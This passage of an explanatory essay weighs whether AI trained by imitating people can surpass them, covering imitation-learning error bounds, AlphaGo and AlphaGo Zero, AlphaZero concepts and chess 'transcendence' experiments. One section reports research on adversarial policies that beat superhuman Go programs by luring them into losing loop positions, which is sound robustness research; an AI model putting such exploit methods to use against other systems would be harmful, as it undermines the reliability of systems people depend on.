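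His point about consequences still holds, though, because the results recorded in human text followed from other people's actions. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, many of whom die. A network trained to predict hospital records will learn to predict death after the drug, and its predictions will be accurate even if the drug saves lives. A system that could decide who received the drug would have a way to find out whether it helps. Reports of randomised trials partly make up for this because those trials assigned treatment by chance, but they cover only the questions that people thought to test.

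In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Sutton (2025) accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. They argue that imitation alone "likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, because developers are using up the good human data and because that data does not contain new theorems and technologies. They propose a research programme in which systems learn mainly from data they generate by acting, since this data improves as the system does.

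Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with software checking each one.

Silver and Sutton give the most detail about the ceiling set by human judgement, which also applies to some reinforcement learning. If an expert rates cake recipes by reading them, a system that learns from the ratings can't discover a good recipe that the expert fails to appreciate. It could discover one if people baked the cakes and reported how they tasted. Silver and Sutton call this kind of feedback a grounded reward, and their other examples include exam results, heart rate and carbon dioxide measurements. Still, people can often recognise good work they couldn't have done themselves, such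 as a short proof or a funny joke. A system that learns from their ratings could therefore surpass what they can do, up to the limit of what they can recognise.

Silver and Sutton also imagine training an agent on the thoughts and expert answers of earlier periods. An agent from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. They argue that people got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and that a system without such contact will become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. The example assumes that the old texts held nothing from which a reader could have seen further. Kepler's use of Brahe's records suggests that they sometimes did. (Models trained only on old text could put this to the test.)

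Patel gave the usual reply in the interview. A system that starts from nothing may never solve a hard problem, and so never earn a reward. Imitating people gives it reasonable first attempts, some of which are right, and it can then learn from experience. Patel pointed out that language models trained in this way had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

Sutton granted that mathematics is different from the physical world. A model can have the goal of finding a proof and can work out the consequences of assumptions by computation, whereas it has to learn about the physical world by seeing what happens. But he still rejected imitation as a starting point. He said that starting with human knowledge did not have to be bad in principle but always had been in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. AlphaProof, which began with human proofs, is hard to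 reconcile with that claim, but it fits the milder view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

Sutton also argued that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in its training data, but that nothing in it favours a solution that carries over to new ones. When Patel mentioned the range of Olympiad problems that models could now solve, Sutton answered that nobody knows what such models have already seen, and that if a problem has only one solution, finding it is not generalisation. His first point is a fair demand for controlled experiments, but success in mathematics could hardly ever meet the standard set by his second.

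Some of the disagreement is about which question to ask. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying human knowledge does not answer AI's deepest question, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems". Building a model that can know or do things no person can would not necessarily answer that question.

### Mistakes that compound

A theorem about imitation learning gives Sutton's worry about feedback a precise form. Suppose that an imitator learns from recordings of an expert driver who never leaves the lane. The imitator drifts slightly, sees a view of the road that appears in none of the recordings, and makes a worse mistake as a result. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result, which two of them had proved earlier:

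cost of the imitator ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

T is the number of steps in the task, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the imitator acts differently from the expert in situations the expert encounters. For some tasks, the imitator's extra penalty does grow with the square of T.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes a short derivation. The probability that the imitator makes its first mistake at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). If it is completely lost from then on, it fails at all the T − t + 1 steps that remain, counting the mistake itself. Multiplying the two and adding up over every t gives roughly εT²/2 when εT is small. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the expected number of failed steps is:

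| Steps in the task | If the imitator recovers at once | If it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

If an imitator can't recover from its mistakes, doubling the length of a task from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples its total error. A language model faces a similar risk in a long proof because in use, unlike in pretraining, it has to continue its own text, including any wrong steps.

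Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, called DAgger. They let the learner act, asked the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, and added the answers to the training data. If the expert could recover from any of the learner's mistakes within a few steps, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T. DAgger did better than earlier methods on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. But it needs an expert who can answer questions during training, which a fixed collection of text cannot provide.

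Later work found that the problem is smaller than it looked, at least under certain assumptions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitators trained on the logarithmic loss, the loss used in pretraining. They assumed that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the learner uses the same weights at every step, and that some setting of those weights would copy the expert exactly. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the bound on the shortfall then grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square. If the total reward doesn't depend on the task's length, the bound does not grow at all.

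Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not widen the gap between imitator and expert in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Small language-generation experiments gave broadly the same result, with more complications. But they also proved that when the expert's choices are partly random, the gap must sometimes grow with the square of the task's length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Human text is closer to this case, since people continue the same passage in different ways. There may also be no setting of a network's weights that copies them exactly.

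Whether models recover from their errors therefore matters a great deal. People's writing contains corrections as well as errors, and Patel observed that models' chains of thought do too. A model that reliably corrects itself is closer to the middle column of the table than to the right column.

The theorem also leaves room for an imitator to outperform its expert, because it only limits how far the imitator can fall below the expert in the worst case. It bears indirectly on whether a model can reason beyond what humans know. A proof beyond human reach may well be long, and a model that goes irrecoverably wrong after 200 steps will never finish it, however capable it is at each step.

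### Inventing a concept that no data call for

Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models lack one kind of reasoning altogether. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, uses a classification from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Take the rule that rain wets the grass, the case that it rained last night, and the result that the grass is wet:

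- Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. It rained, so the grass must be wet.
- Induction goes from many cases and results to the rule. After every rainy night the grass was wet, so rain wets grass.
- Abduction goes from a surprising result to whatever would explain it. The grass is wet, so perhaps it rained.

Abduction can also mean inventing a new rule, as someone who had never heard of rain would have to do. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot invent rules in this way.

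His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it, which is why all bodies fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learned by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy argues that even if such a system had detected Mercury's drift, adding a planet would have been easier than revising its account of space and time.

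Einstein started from a thought experiment instead. A person falling from a roof feels no gravity, and a physicist in a lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall to the floor just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy believes that this insight came from imagining bodily sensations, and he quotes Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. A system that has only processed descriptions of falling would have nothing comparable to draw on. Zahavy also cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who holds that current systems lack the internal models of the world they would need to reason about physical reality. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a simulated world in which an AI can act, for example by cutting the cable of the lift.

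Zahavy concedes that a language model might notice that Newton's mechanics conflicts with the theory of electromagnetism, and that it could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a disease, and denies only that they can do the kind that needs an explanation for which no words exist yet. He limits the proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences because mathematics studies formal systems, not physical objects.

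The claim about missing data holds better for 1907 than for 1915. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein knew by the summer of 1915 that his draft theory failed to explain Mercury's orbit, and he found that the new equations did explain it a week before he published their final form. The anomaly helped him tell a wrong version of the theory from a right one, though it did not suggest the original idea.

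A more serious problem is that Zahavy's argument conflates two kinds of error signal. Gradient descent needs a prediction error to change a network's weights, but a trained network can work on a problem without one, as Einstein did. It could start from a contradiction between two theories, which Zahavy agrees it might find, and try out assumptions that would resolve the contradiction. The lack of data shows that Einstein did not reach general relativity by fitting anomalies. To show that a language model could not reach it, Zahavy also needs the premise that the leap requires physical sensation, and his evidence for that is mostly Einstein's account of his own thinking. The facts behind the thought experiment, that all bodies fall alike and that a falling person feels weightless, are easy to put into words.

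Training might still never produce a system that looks for such assumptions. Zahavy considers the suggestion that Einstein was compressing after all, by bringing inertia and gravity under one idea. He replies that the theory looks simple only in hindsight, and that Einstein worked through years of complicated and mistaken equations to reach it. Gu and colleagues similarly found that small networks did not use capacity on material that barely improved their predictions. But this is an argument against a model discovering relativity *during* pretraining, and a much weaker one against a trained model discovering it by reasoning for a long time afterwards.

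Zahavy's history also fits poorly with Silver and Sutton's. They hold that people left each old way of thinking by running experiments and observing the results, but in his account Einstein's decisive step beyond Newton needed hardly any new observations. If Zahavy is right about Einstein, being cut off from the world does not by itself make a system an echo chamber.

### What would count against each argument

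No experiment could refute the formula for the minimum of the loss. But a base model would undermine the formula's use as a ceiling if, while sampling from its own probabilities, it outperformed everyone who wrote its training text on questions they had to answer by thinking and could not simply look up or measure. A model that did so after reinforcement learning would not be a counterexample, because that training is meant to move it away from the minimum. Finding the right answer inside a network that outputs the wrong one would support the reply that predictors contain knowledge their output doesn't show.

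The elicitation argument would fail if a prompt alone could regularly get a base model to produce checkable work beyond anything in its training data. If no prompt worked, but fine-tuning on too few examples to teach the skill did, then the difficulty of eliciting the skill would be real, but the network would already have learned it.

The best evidence against Sutton would be a model trained only on text that predicted the results of new experiments better than experts in the field. Olympiad medals are weaker evidence, because he accepts that mathematics has a goal. If a language model kept improving through trial and error in the physical world, that would be evidence against his view that imitation is the wrong place to start, but it would also be what Silver and Sutton predict in their paper. To test whether errors compound, one would have to measure how failures increase with the length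 of a task and how often a model recovers from its mistakes.

Zahavy's claim can be tested most directly. The test would be to train a model only on text from before some discovery in physics, give it no access to a simulated or physical world, and see whether it comes up with the new assumption itself. Deriving the consequences of an assumption someone else supplied would not be enough, since Zahavy already expects models to manage that. The prompts would also have to avoid giving the answer away, which is hard to ensure when the people writing them already know about the discovery.

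## What AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero show

Both sides of the argument cite the game of Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo started by imitating human players and in 2016 beat one of the best. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, never saw a human game and became much stronger. Neither program is a language model, but their developers measured how well the part trained to imitate humans played on its own, which is hard to do with a modern chatbot.

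A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every line of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrowed its search by using neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions as it looked ahead.

### A network that copied human moves

AlphaGo's developers trained a 13-layer network on 160,000 games from KGS, an online Go server, to predict the player's move in each position. The players were strong amateurs, ranked from 6 to 9 dan, and the games contained 29.4 million positions. Like pretraining, this is imitation learning. On games it had not seen, the best version of the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

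When both networks chose moves without looking ahead, the one that predicted human moves with 57.0% accuracy won 69% of its games against one with 55.4% accuracy. But the more accurate network took more than ten times as long on each position. When the two networks guided AlphaGo's search instead, the slower one won only 5% of the games, so the developers used the less accurate network in matches.

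Silver and colleagues compared players on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games and corresponds to roughly one amateur dan. The imitation network alone was rated 1,517, while Crazy Stone, a commercial program that had reached 6 dan on KGS, was rated 1,929. By that rough conversion, the network played at about 4 dan, below the weakest players in its training data.

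Pooling the choices of many players produced a network that played worse than they did, whereas the example of the proofreader who follows the majority spelling would suggest a network better than any of them. One likely reason is that the players read ahead before they moved, while the network had to arrive at the same moves in a few thousandths of a second.

### Learning from wins

Next, the developers copied the imitation network and improved the copy by self-play, matching it against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training software made each of the winner's moves a little more likely and each of the loser's moves a little less likely. The copy played 1.28 million games in one day.

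The new network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, although Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations for each move and the network did not look ahead. An earlier network that had only learned to predict human moves had won 11% against Pachi. On the Elo scale, winning 80% of games corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, so self-play probably raised the network's rating to somewhere near 1,760. The gain was large for a day's training, but the network was still far below professional level.

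AlphaGo also needed a network to estimate who would win from a given position. The developers first trained one on the KGS games, and it memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. A game supplies about 180 positions but only one result, so 160,000 games offered too few independent examples. The developers therefore had the self-play network play more than 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as on the training positions. In this case there were too few human games, and self-play could supply as many as the developers wanted.

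### How the search used the networks

AlphaGo's method of looking ahead is called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs thousands of simulations from the current position, and each simulation has four steps:

1. Follow moves that earlier simulations have already explored. At each position, take the move with the highest sum of two numbers: its average result so far and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the probability that the imitation network gives the move, and N is how often the search has already tried it.
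2. On reaching a new position, ask the imitation network for the probabilities of the moves available there.
3. Estimate who is winning. AlphaGo averaged the estimate of the value network (the one that predicts the winner) with the result of a rollout, which is a very fast game played out to the end. A small program that predicted human moves only 24.2% of the time chose the rollout's moves, in about two millionths of a second each.
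4. Add this estimate to the running average of every move along the path.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

AlphaGo played better when P came from the imitation network than when it came from the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best move.

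The bonus formula shows why that would matter. If the favourite move's average result is no better than the starting value of an untried move, the search first tries the other move when the favourite's visits exceed roughly the ratio of their two probabilities. If the imitation network gives the favourite 40% and the other move 5%, the search tries the other move after about 8 visits to the favourite. If the self-play network gives them 90% and 0.1%, it takes about 900. A network that is usually right can therefore be worse for the search than one that spreads probability over more moves, because the search can correct a bad suggestion but may run out of time before it tries a move that the network nearly ruled out.

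For judging positions, however, a value network that learned from the self-play network's games did better than one based on the imitation network.

### The strength of each part

The developers also ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. Each version had five seconds per move on one machine.

| Version | What it learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network, no search | Human games | 1,517 |
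| Imitation network and search, judging by rollouts | Human games | 2,416 |
| Imitation network and search, judging by value network | Human games and self-play | 2,177 |
| All parts together | Human games and self-play | 2,890 |

The version rated 2,416 is the most informative about what imitation can do. It learned only from human games, since its fast rollout program was also trained to predict human moves. Search raised its rating 900 points above that of the imitation network alone, to about two dan above Crazy Stone. That is within the range of the amateurs who supplied the data, and probably above many of them. The program went beyond imitation, though, because it scored the end of each rollout by the rules and so was finding out which lines of play won.

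Adding the value network, which was trained on self-play games, raised the rating by another 474 points. AlphaGo on one machine was then about level with Fan Hui, the European champion, whose rating was 2,908. Running on many machines, it reached 3,140, and in October 2015 it beat Fan Hui 5–0 in a formal match, though he won two of five faster, informal games. More search also made AlphaGo much stronger without any change to the networks. At two seconds per move, going from one search thread to 40 raised its rating from 2,203 to 2,890.

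### Move 37

In March 2016, a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, 4–1 in a five-game match in Seoul. This version had larger networks, and its developers had repeatedly retrained its value network on games the whole program played against itself.

AlphaGo's most famous move, move 37 of the second game, surprised the commentators. Google puts the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, a figure that Google Arts & Culture attributes to AlphaGo's own calculations. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of the program as a machine that calculated probabilities, but considered it creative after this move.

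The figure shows that imitation and search can favour different moves within one program. The part that had learned from people estimated that almost nobody would play the move, but the program played it because everything else favoured it. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move's estimated chance of winning must have been very high to overcome such a low probability. By the rule above, if the move rated most likely had a probability of 40%, the search would have tried that move about 4,000 times before it tried move 37 once. The search then had to find good results for move 37 often enough for it to overtake the other move.

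But people can still find moves with such a low probability. In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which AlphaGo also rated at 1 in 10,000, and he won. Taken together, moves this unlikely may not be rare. If 200 of the 250 legal moves in a position each had that probability, people would play one of them about once every 50 moves. Most of those would be mistakes, and move 37 was unusual because it was good. It is a fair example of a useful idea that the players in the training data did not have, but the idea did not come from the imitation network.

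### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and the rules of the game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network with two outputs, a probability for every move and a forecast of the winner. Its search worked much like AlphaGo's, without the rollouts. For training, the program played itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move, and the developers adjusted the network to reduce this loss:

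l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 otherwise, and v is the network's forecast of z. Early in a game, π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move before searching. The last term penalizes large weights.

The middle term is the cross-entropy, the same quantity that pretraining reduces. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learned largely by imitation, but it imitated its own choices after a search of 1,600 simulations. Suppose the network assigns three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search visits them 400, 1,100 and 100 times. Training then pushes the probabilities towards 25%, 69% and 6%. A network that minimised this term would choose moves exactly as the search had, much as a perfect predictor of human text would write as people do. But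 the next search looks ahead using the improved network, so it produces better moves to imitate, whereas human text does not improve as the model does.

The developers added random noise so that the search would try unlikely moves. They also tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far, and used it to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of the test games.

After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, now known as AlphaGo Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using four of Google's specialised chips against 48. The developers then trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games, and compared it with the earlier programs at five seconds per move:

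| Program | Human games in training? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, to begin with | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes, to begin with | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes, to begin with | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | No | 3,055 |

Even after training, AlphaGo Zero's rating dropped by more than 2,100 points when it played without search. But the network alone, which looked no moves ahead, was still rated slightly above Fan Hui. Through self-play, it had learned much of what the earlier program had to find by searching.

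The program also rediscovered a good deal of human knowledge, including standard corner sequences that professionals use. It later came to play previously unknown variations more often than the standard ones. It learned ladders, long chains of captures that human beginners learn early, much later than more sophisticated ideas.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weaker evidence against training on human games than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues trained networks of the old and new designs on the same set of self-play games. Using a more modern kind of layer added over 600 Elo points, and combining the separate policy and value networks into one added about another 600. A large part of AlphaGo Zero's lead may therefore have come from its network design rather than the source of its training games.

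### The same network trained on human games

A better comparison keeps the design fixed. The developers trained one copy of AlphaGo Zero's network to predict the moves in the KGS games and another by self-play. They then tested both on professional games that neither had trained on.

| Training | Professional's move predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
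| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network that trained on human games predicted human moves better. Used with search, it also played better at first, but the self-taught player defeated it within 24 hours. (The paper says in passing that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who would win. Its own figures, where a lower error is better, show the reverse.)

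Among networks trained on human games, those that predicted human moves more accurately had also played better. This relationship broke down with AlphaGo Zero. The formula for the minimum of the loss implies that it eventually must, because beyond some point a stronger player will match human moves less often. Still, AlphaGo Zero's first choice was the professional's move about half the time, although it was not trained on human games. Much of what good human players do is simply good play, which a program can learn without their examples.

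This comparison is cleaner than the 100–0 match, but still imperfect. The self-taught network learned from about 30 times as many games. The other network copied amateurs' moves, and nobody tried the same experiment with millions of games by top professionals. When training on human games, the developers also gave predicting the winner a hundredth of the usual weight to stop the network from memorising results, which may have made it worse at evaluating positions.

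Both players could search, so the ability to look ahead does not by itself explain why AlphaGo Zero was stronger. Its self-taught network had also learned from what the search found.

### Did the student exceed its masters?

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from AlphaGo that students can surpass their teachers. They note that AlphaGo Zero became even stronger without training on human games. To them, this suggests that the main limit is more likely the system's design or the amount of computation it can use before it plays than human data.

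AlphaGo Master is the best evidence that learning from humans first need not limit a system to human level. It started by learning from human games and kept some hand-designed features, but otherwise used AlphaGo Zero's method. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. This result also counts against Sutton's claim that starting with human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice.

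AlphaGo Master, which was first trained on human games, lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the AlphaGo Zero results to suggest that systems based on reinforcement learning can far outperform those that rely on human expertise. But the two programs also differed in their features and their use of rollouts, so the score does not show how much, if at all, training on human games weakened AlphaGo Master.

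The opposite reading is that imitation stayed below the best human level, and that the rest of AlphaGo's strength came from search and from knowing who had won. The measurements fit this reading well. The first imitation network was weaker than the amateurs it copied. With search and rollouts, it was roughly as strong as they were. It reached professional level only after the developers added an evaluation of positions learned from self-play. Silver and colleagues wrote that human data may limit the performance of systems that learn to reproduce it.

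The two readings answer different questions and can both be right. AlphaGo shows that a system that starts by imitating people can go on to surpass them, but it did not surpass the best players by imitation alone. It therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training on human data doesn't permanently limit a system, but gives little support to their more ambitious claim that training to predict people is enough in principle to surpass them. The Go results also don't prove that imitation must fail, because they come from small networks that chose moves without intermediate reasoning steps. Researchers have since trained chess models on human games without search, which tests imitation more directly.

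### Teaching the program's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, learned chess from the rules alone and became stronger than any human player. It has provided a way to check whether such a program wins only by calculating more than people can, or also uses ideas that people could learn.

In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts inside AlphaZero that chess players lacked. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and found candidates by comparing lines of play AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected. They kept a candidate only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples, and only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's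 solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

Only four people took part, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to the kind of puzzle. The score also measured how often the players found AlphaZero's moves, not whether they won more games. Even so, the result suggests that some of AlphaZero's advantage consists of ideas that people can learn but had missed in centuries of chess. This meets the standard of a new result. But AlphaZero found those ideas through self-play and search, so the experiment shows that there were new ideas to find, not that a model could find them in human records.

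### The weakness self-play left behind

Superhuman Go programs also have weaknesses that few amateurs would have. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The attacker does not play well, but it lures KataGo into building a group of stones in a loop, then gradually surrounds the loop. KataGo treats its group as safe until it is too late to save it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attacker won 97.3% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be superhuman, and that the trick also works on other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

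From December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting a small fraction of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such loops. KataGo then defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers and found that they could still beat KataGo. One won 91% of games against the network from December 2023 with a completely different attack, which led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. That attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. But another attacker, which used a larger loop, won 56% of its games against the network from May 2024 even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations for each move.

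Tseng and colleagues also tried two stronger remedies. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, won 81% of games against it at a moderate depth of search. They then built a Go program on a transformer to test whether KataGo's older type of network caused the weakness, but the loop attack beat that program too.

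They suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never encounter the positions in which those habits fail. This resembles the imitator that drifts out of its lane into situations its training didn't cover, except that AlphaGo's successors had plenty of feedback. Learning from results corrects mistakes only in situations the learner encounters. People have the knowledge the program lacks here, since the attack is easy to explain to a beginner and a human expert can use it to beat the program.

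KataGo is still far stronger than ordinary players. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match that year in which Shin, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time against KataGo to give both sides a roughly equal chance. Even in a game as narrow as Go, a program can be far better than people overall and still be worse at something an amateur can learn in a few minutes.

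### How Go differs from text

AlphaGo Zero could test millions of ideas in simulation because the rules of Go determine exactly what position follows any sequence of moves. No model of the wider world has this advantage. A language model can't find out whether a drug works by applying rules, for example. Go games also end with a definite score. A program that checks formal proofs can provide a similarly clear result in mathematics, but no such test exists for most essays, policies or scientific theories.

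Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. Two copies of the same program each win about half their games, so the program can nearly always learn something from the result. The Olmo developers, by contrast, had to select problems of suitable difficulty for their language model, and somebody had to write those problems first.

These differences make it risky to assume that self-play's success in Go will carry over to everything people write about. Go is also an unusually hard domain for imitation. A Go record consists of moves that players chose, and only the final result of each game resembles the entries in Brahe's journal. So the main argument for expecting predictors to surpass people barely applies to the imitation network.

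A Go record also leaves out the player's reasons. A professional may consider dozens of replies before placing a stone, but the record shows only the move. The network has to predict that move without the worked steps that human text often includes. Developers had to build the ability to look ahead into the Go programs, whereas a model trained on text can learn some of it by imitation.

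## Experiments with models trained on weaker players and experts

AlphaGo's developers soon added search and self-play, so the Go results don't show how much a model can achieve through imitation alone. Several later experiments use neither search nor self-play, and the researchers know how skilled each contributor to the training data was.

### Chess without strong players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on games from Lichess, a free chess server that gives every player a numerical rating. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and two others had caps of 1,300 and 1,500. The researchers use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms the players whose games it was trained on.

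Each network had 50 million weights and processed games as text, one character at a time, in standard notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). The text contained only the moves and the final result, with no board or list of rules. To rate the networks, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a leading chess program. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

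The result depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each token with the probability the network computed. At a lower temperature T, it raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At temperatures close to zero, it nearly always picks the most likely token. Low-temperature sampling does not change the network's weights.

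At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1,450 for the first. The network capped at 1,000 was therefore 450 to 500 points better than the best player it had learned from. Neither network exceeded its cap at a temperature of 1, and the network capped at 1,500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

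Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to find out where the improvement came from. Across 100 games by the network capped at 1,000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one blunder, and the network gained most by avoiding blunders.

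### Why a vote can beat every voter

The paper includes a proof that low temperature was necessary, at least in a simplified setting. If every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position, a perfect imitator's probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities. Its expected score is therefore the average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best player's score.

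Choosing the likeliest move works like taking a vote among the players the network learned from. Suppose that many players face a position with seven reasonable-looking moves, and each player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of the six mistakes 10% of the time. A network that samples from these probabilities also finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that always takes the likeliest move finds it every time.

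Now suppose that 80% of the players share a blind spot. They still find the best move 40% of the time, but whenever they miss it they all play the same tempting mistake. The other 20% spread their errors as before. Across all the players, the tempting mistake now has a probability of 50%, the best move has 40%, and the remaining five mistakes have 2% each. Lowering the temperature makes the network worse:

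| Temperature | Best move chosen, scattered errors | Best move chosen, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues proved the general rule that a model imitating experts can beat every one of them at a low enough temperature if and only if it would beat them all by always choosing its most likely answer.

In the first case, each player's most frequent choice is already the best move, so a network trained on just one player could remove that player's random slips. Other cases need several players. For example, two players might each find the best move 40% of the time, with one otherwise always making mistake A and the other always making mistake B. Each player's most frequent move is wrong, but their average gives 40% to the best move and 30% to each mistake, so the best move wins the vote.

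Zhang and colleagues use the same idea to explain why the third network failed. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a noisy player rated 1,500, but a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2,000. The errors that remain at 1,500 would then be ones that nearly all players at that level make. As evidence, they found that players' choices in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating caps.

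That evidence is rather weak. Stronger players would agree more often even if their errors were just as scattered, because they find the best move more often. The measurement also used only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Still, the pattern fits AlphaGo's imitation network, which copied much stronger players but played worse than they did, probably because it could not look ahead.

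Several language models, with between 163 million and 7 billion weights, also answered questions about Wikipedia passages more accurately at lower temperatures. This supports the idea that low temperature removes noise, but the test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data, so it does not show that the models outperformed them. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors in this way gives no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert.

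### Experts who write about what they know

Researchers cannot control what real chess players know, so Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated the contributors in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They started with a graph of about 54,500 facts linking roughly 25,000 people, places and other things, and had a language model replace the names with invented ones so that a pretrained network could not have already learned any of the answers. Each simulated expert received some true facts and some false ones, which a program turned into short paragraphs for training.

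They distinguish three ways in which a model might outperform such experts. The first, skill denoising, is the vote described above. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, a small language model, was trained on the writing of 100 of these experts, and it answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. About 20 experts are right about a typical fact, and the 80 who are wrong give many different answers, so the correct answer is usually the most common one. When the model instead sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

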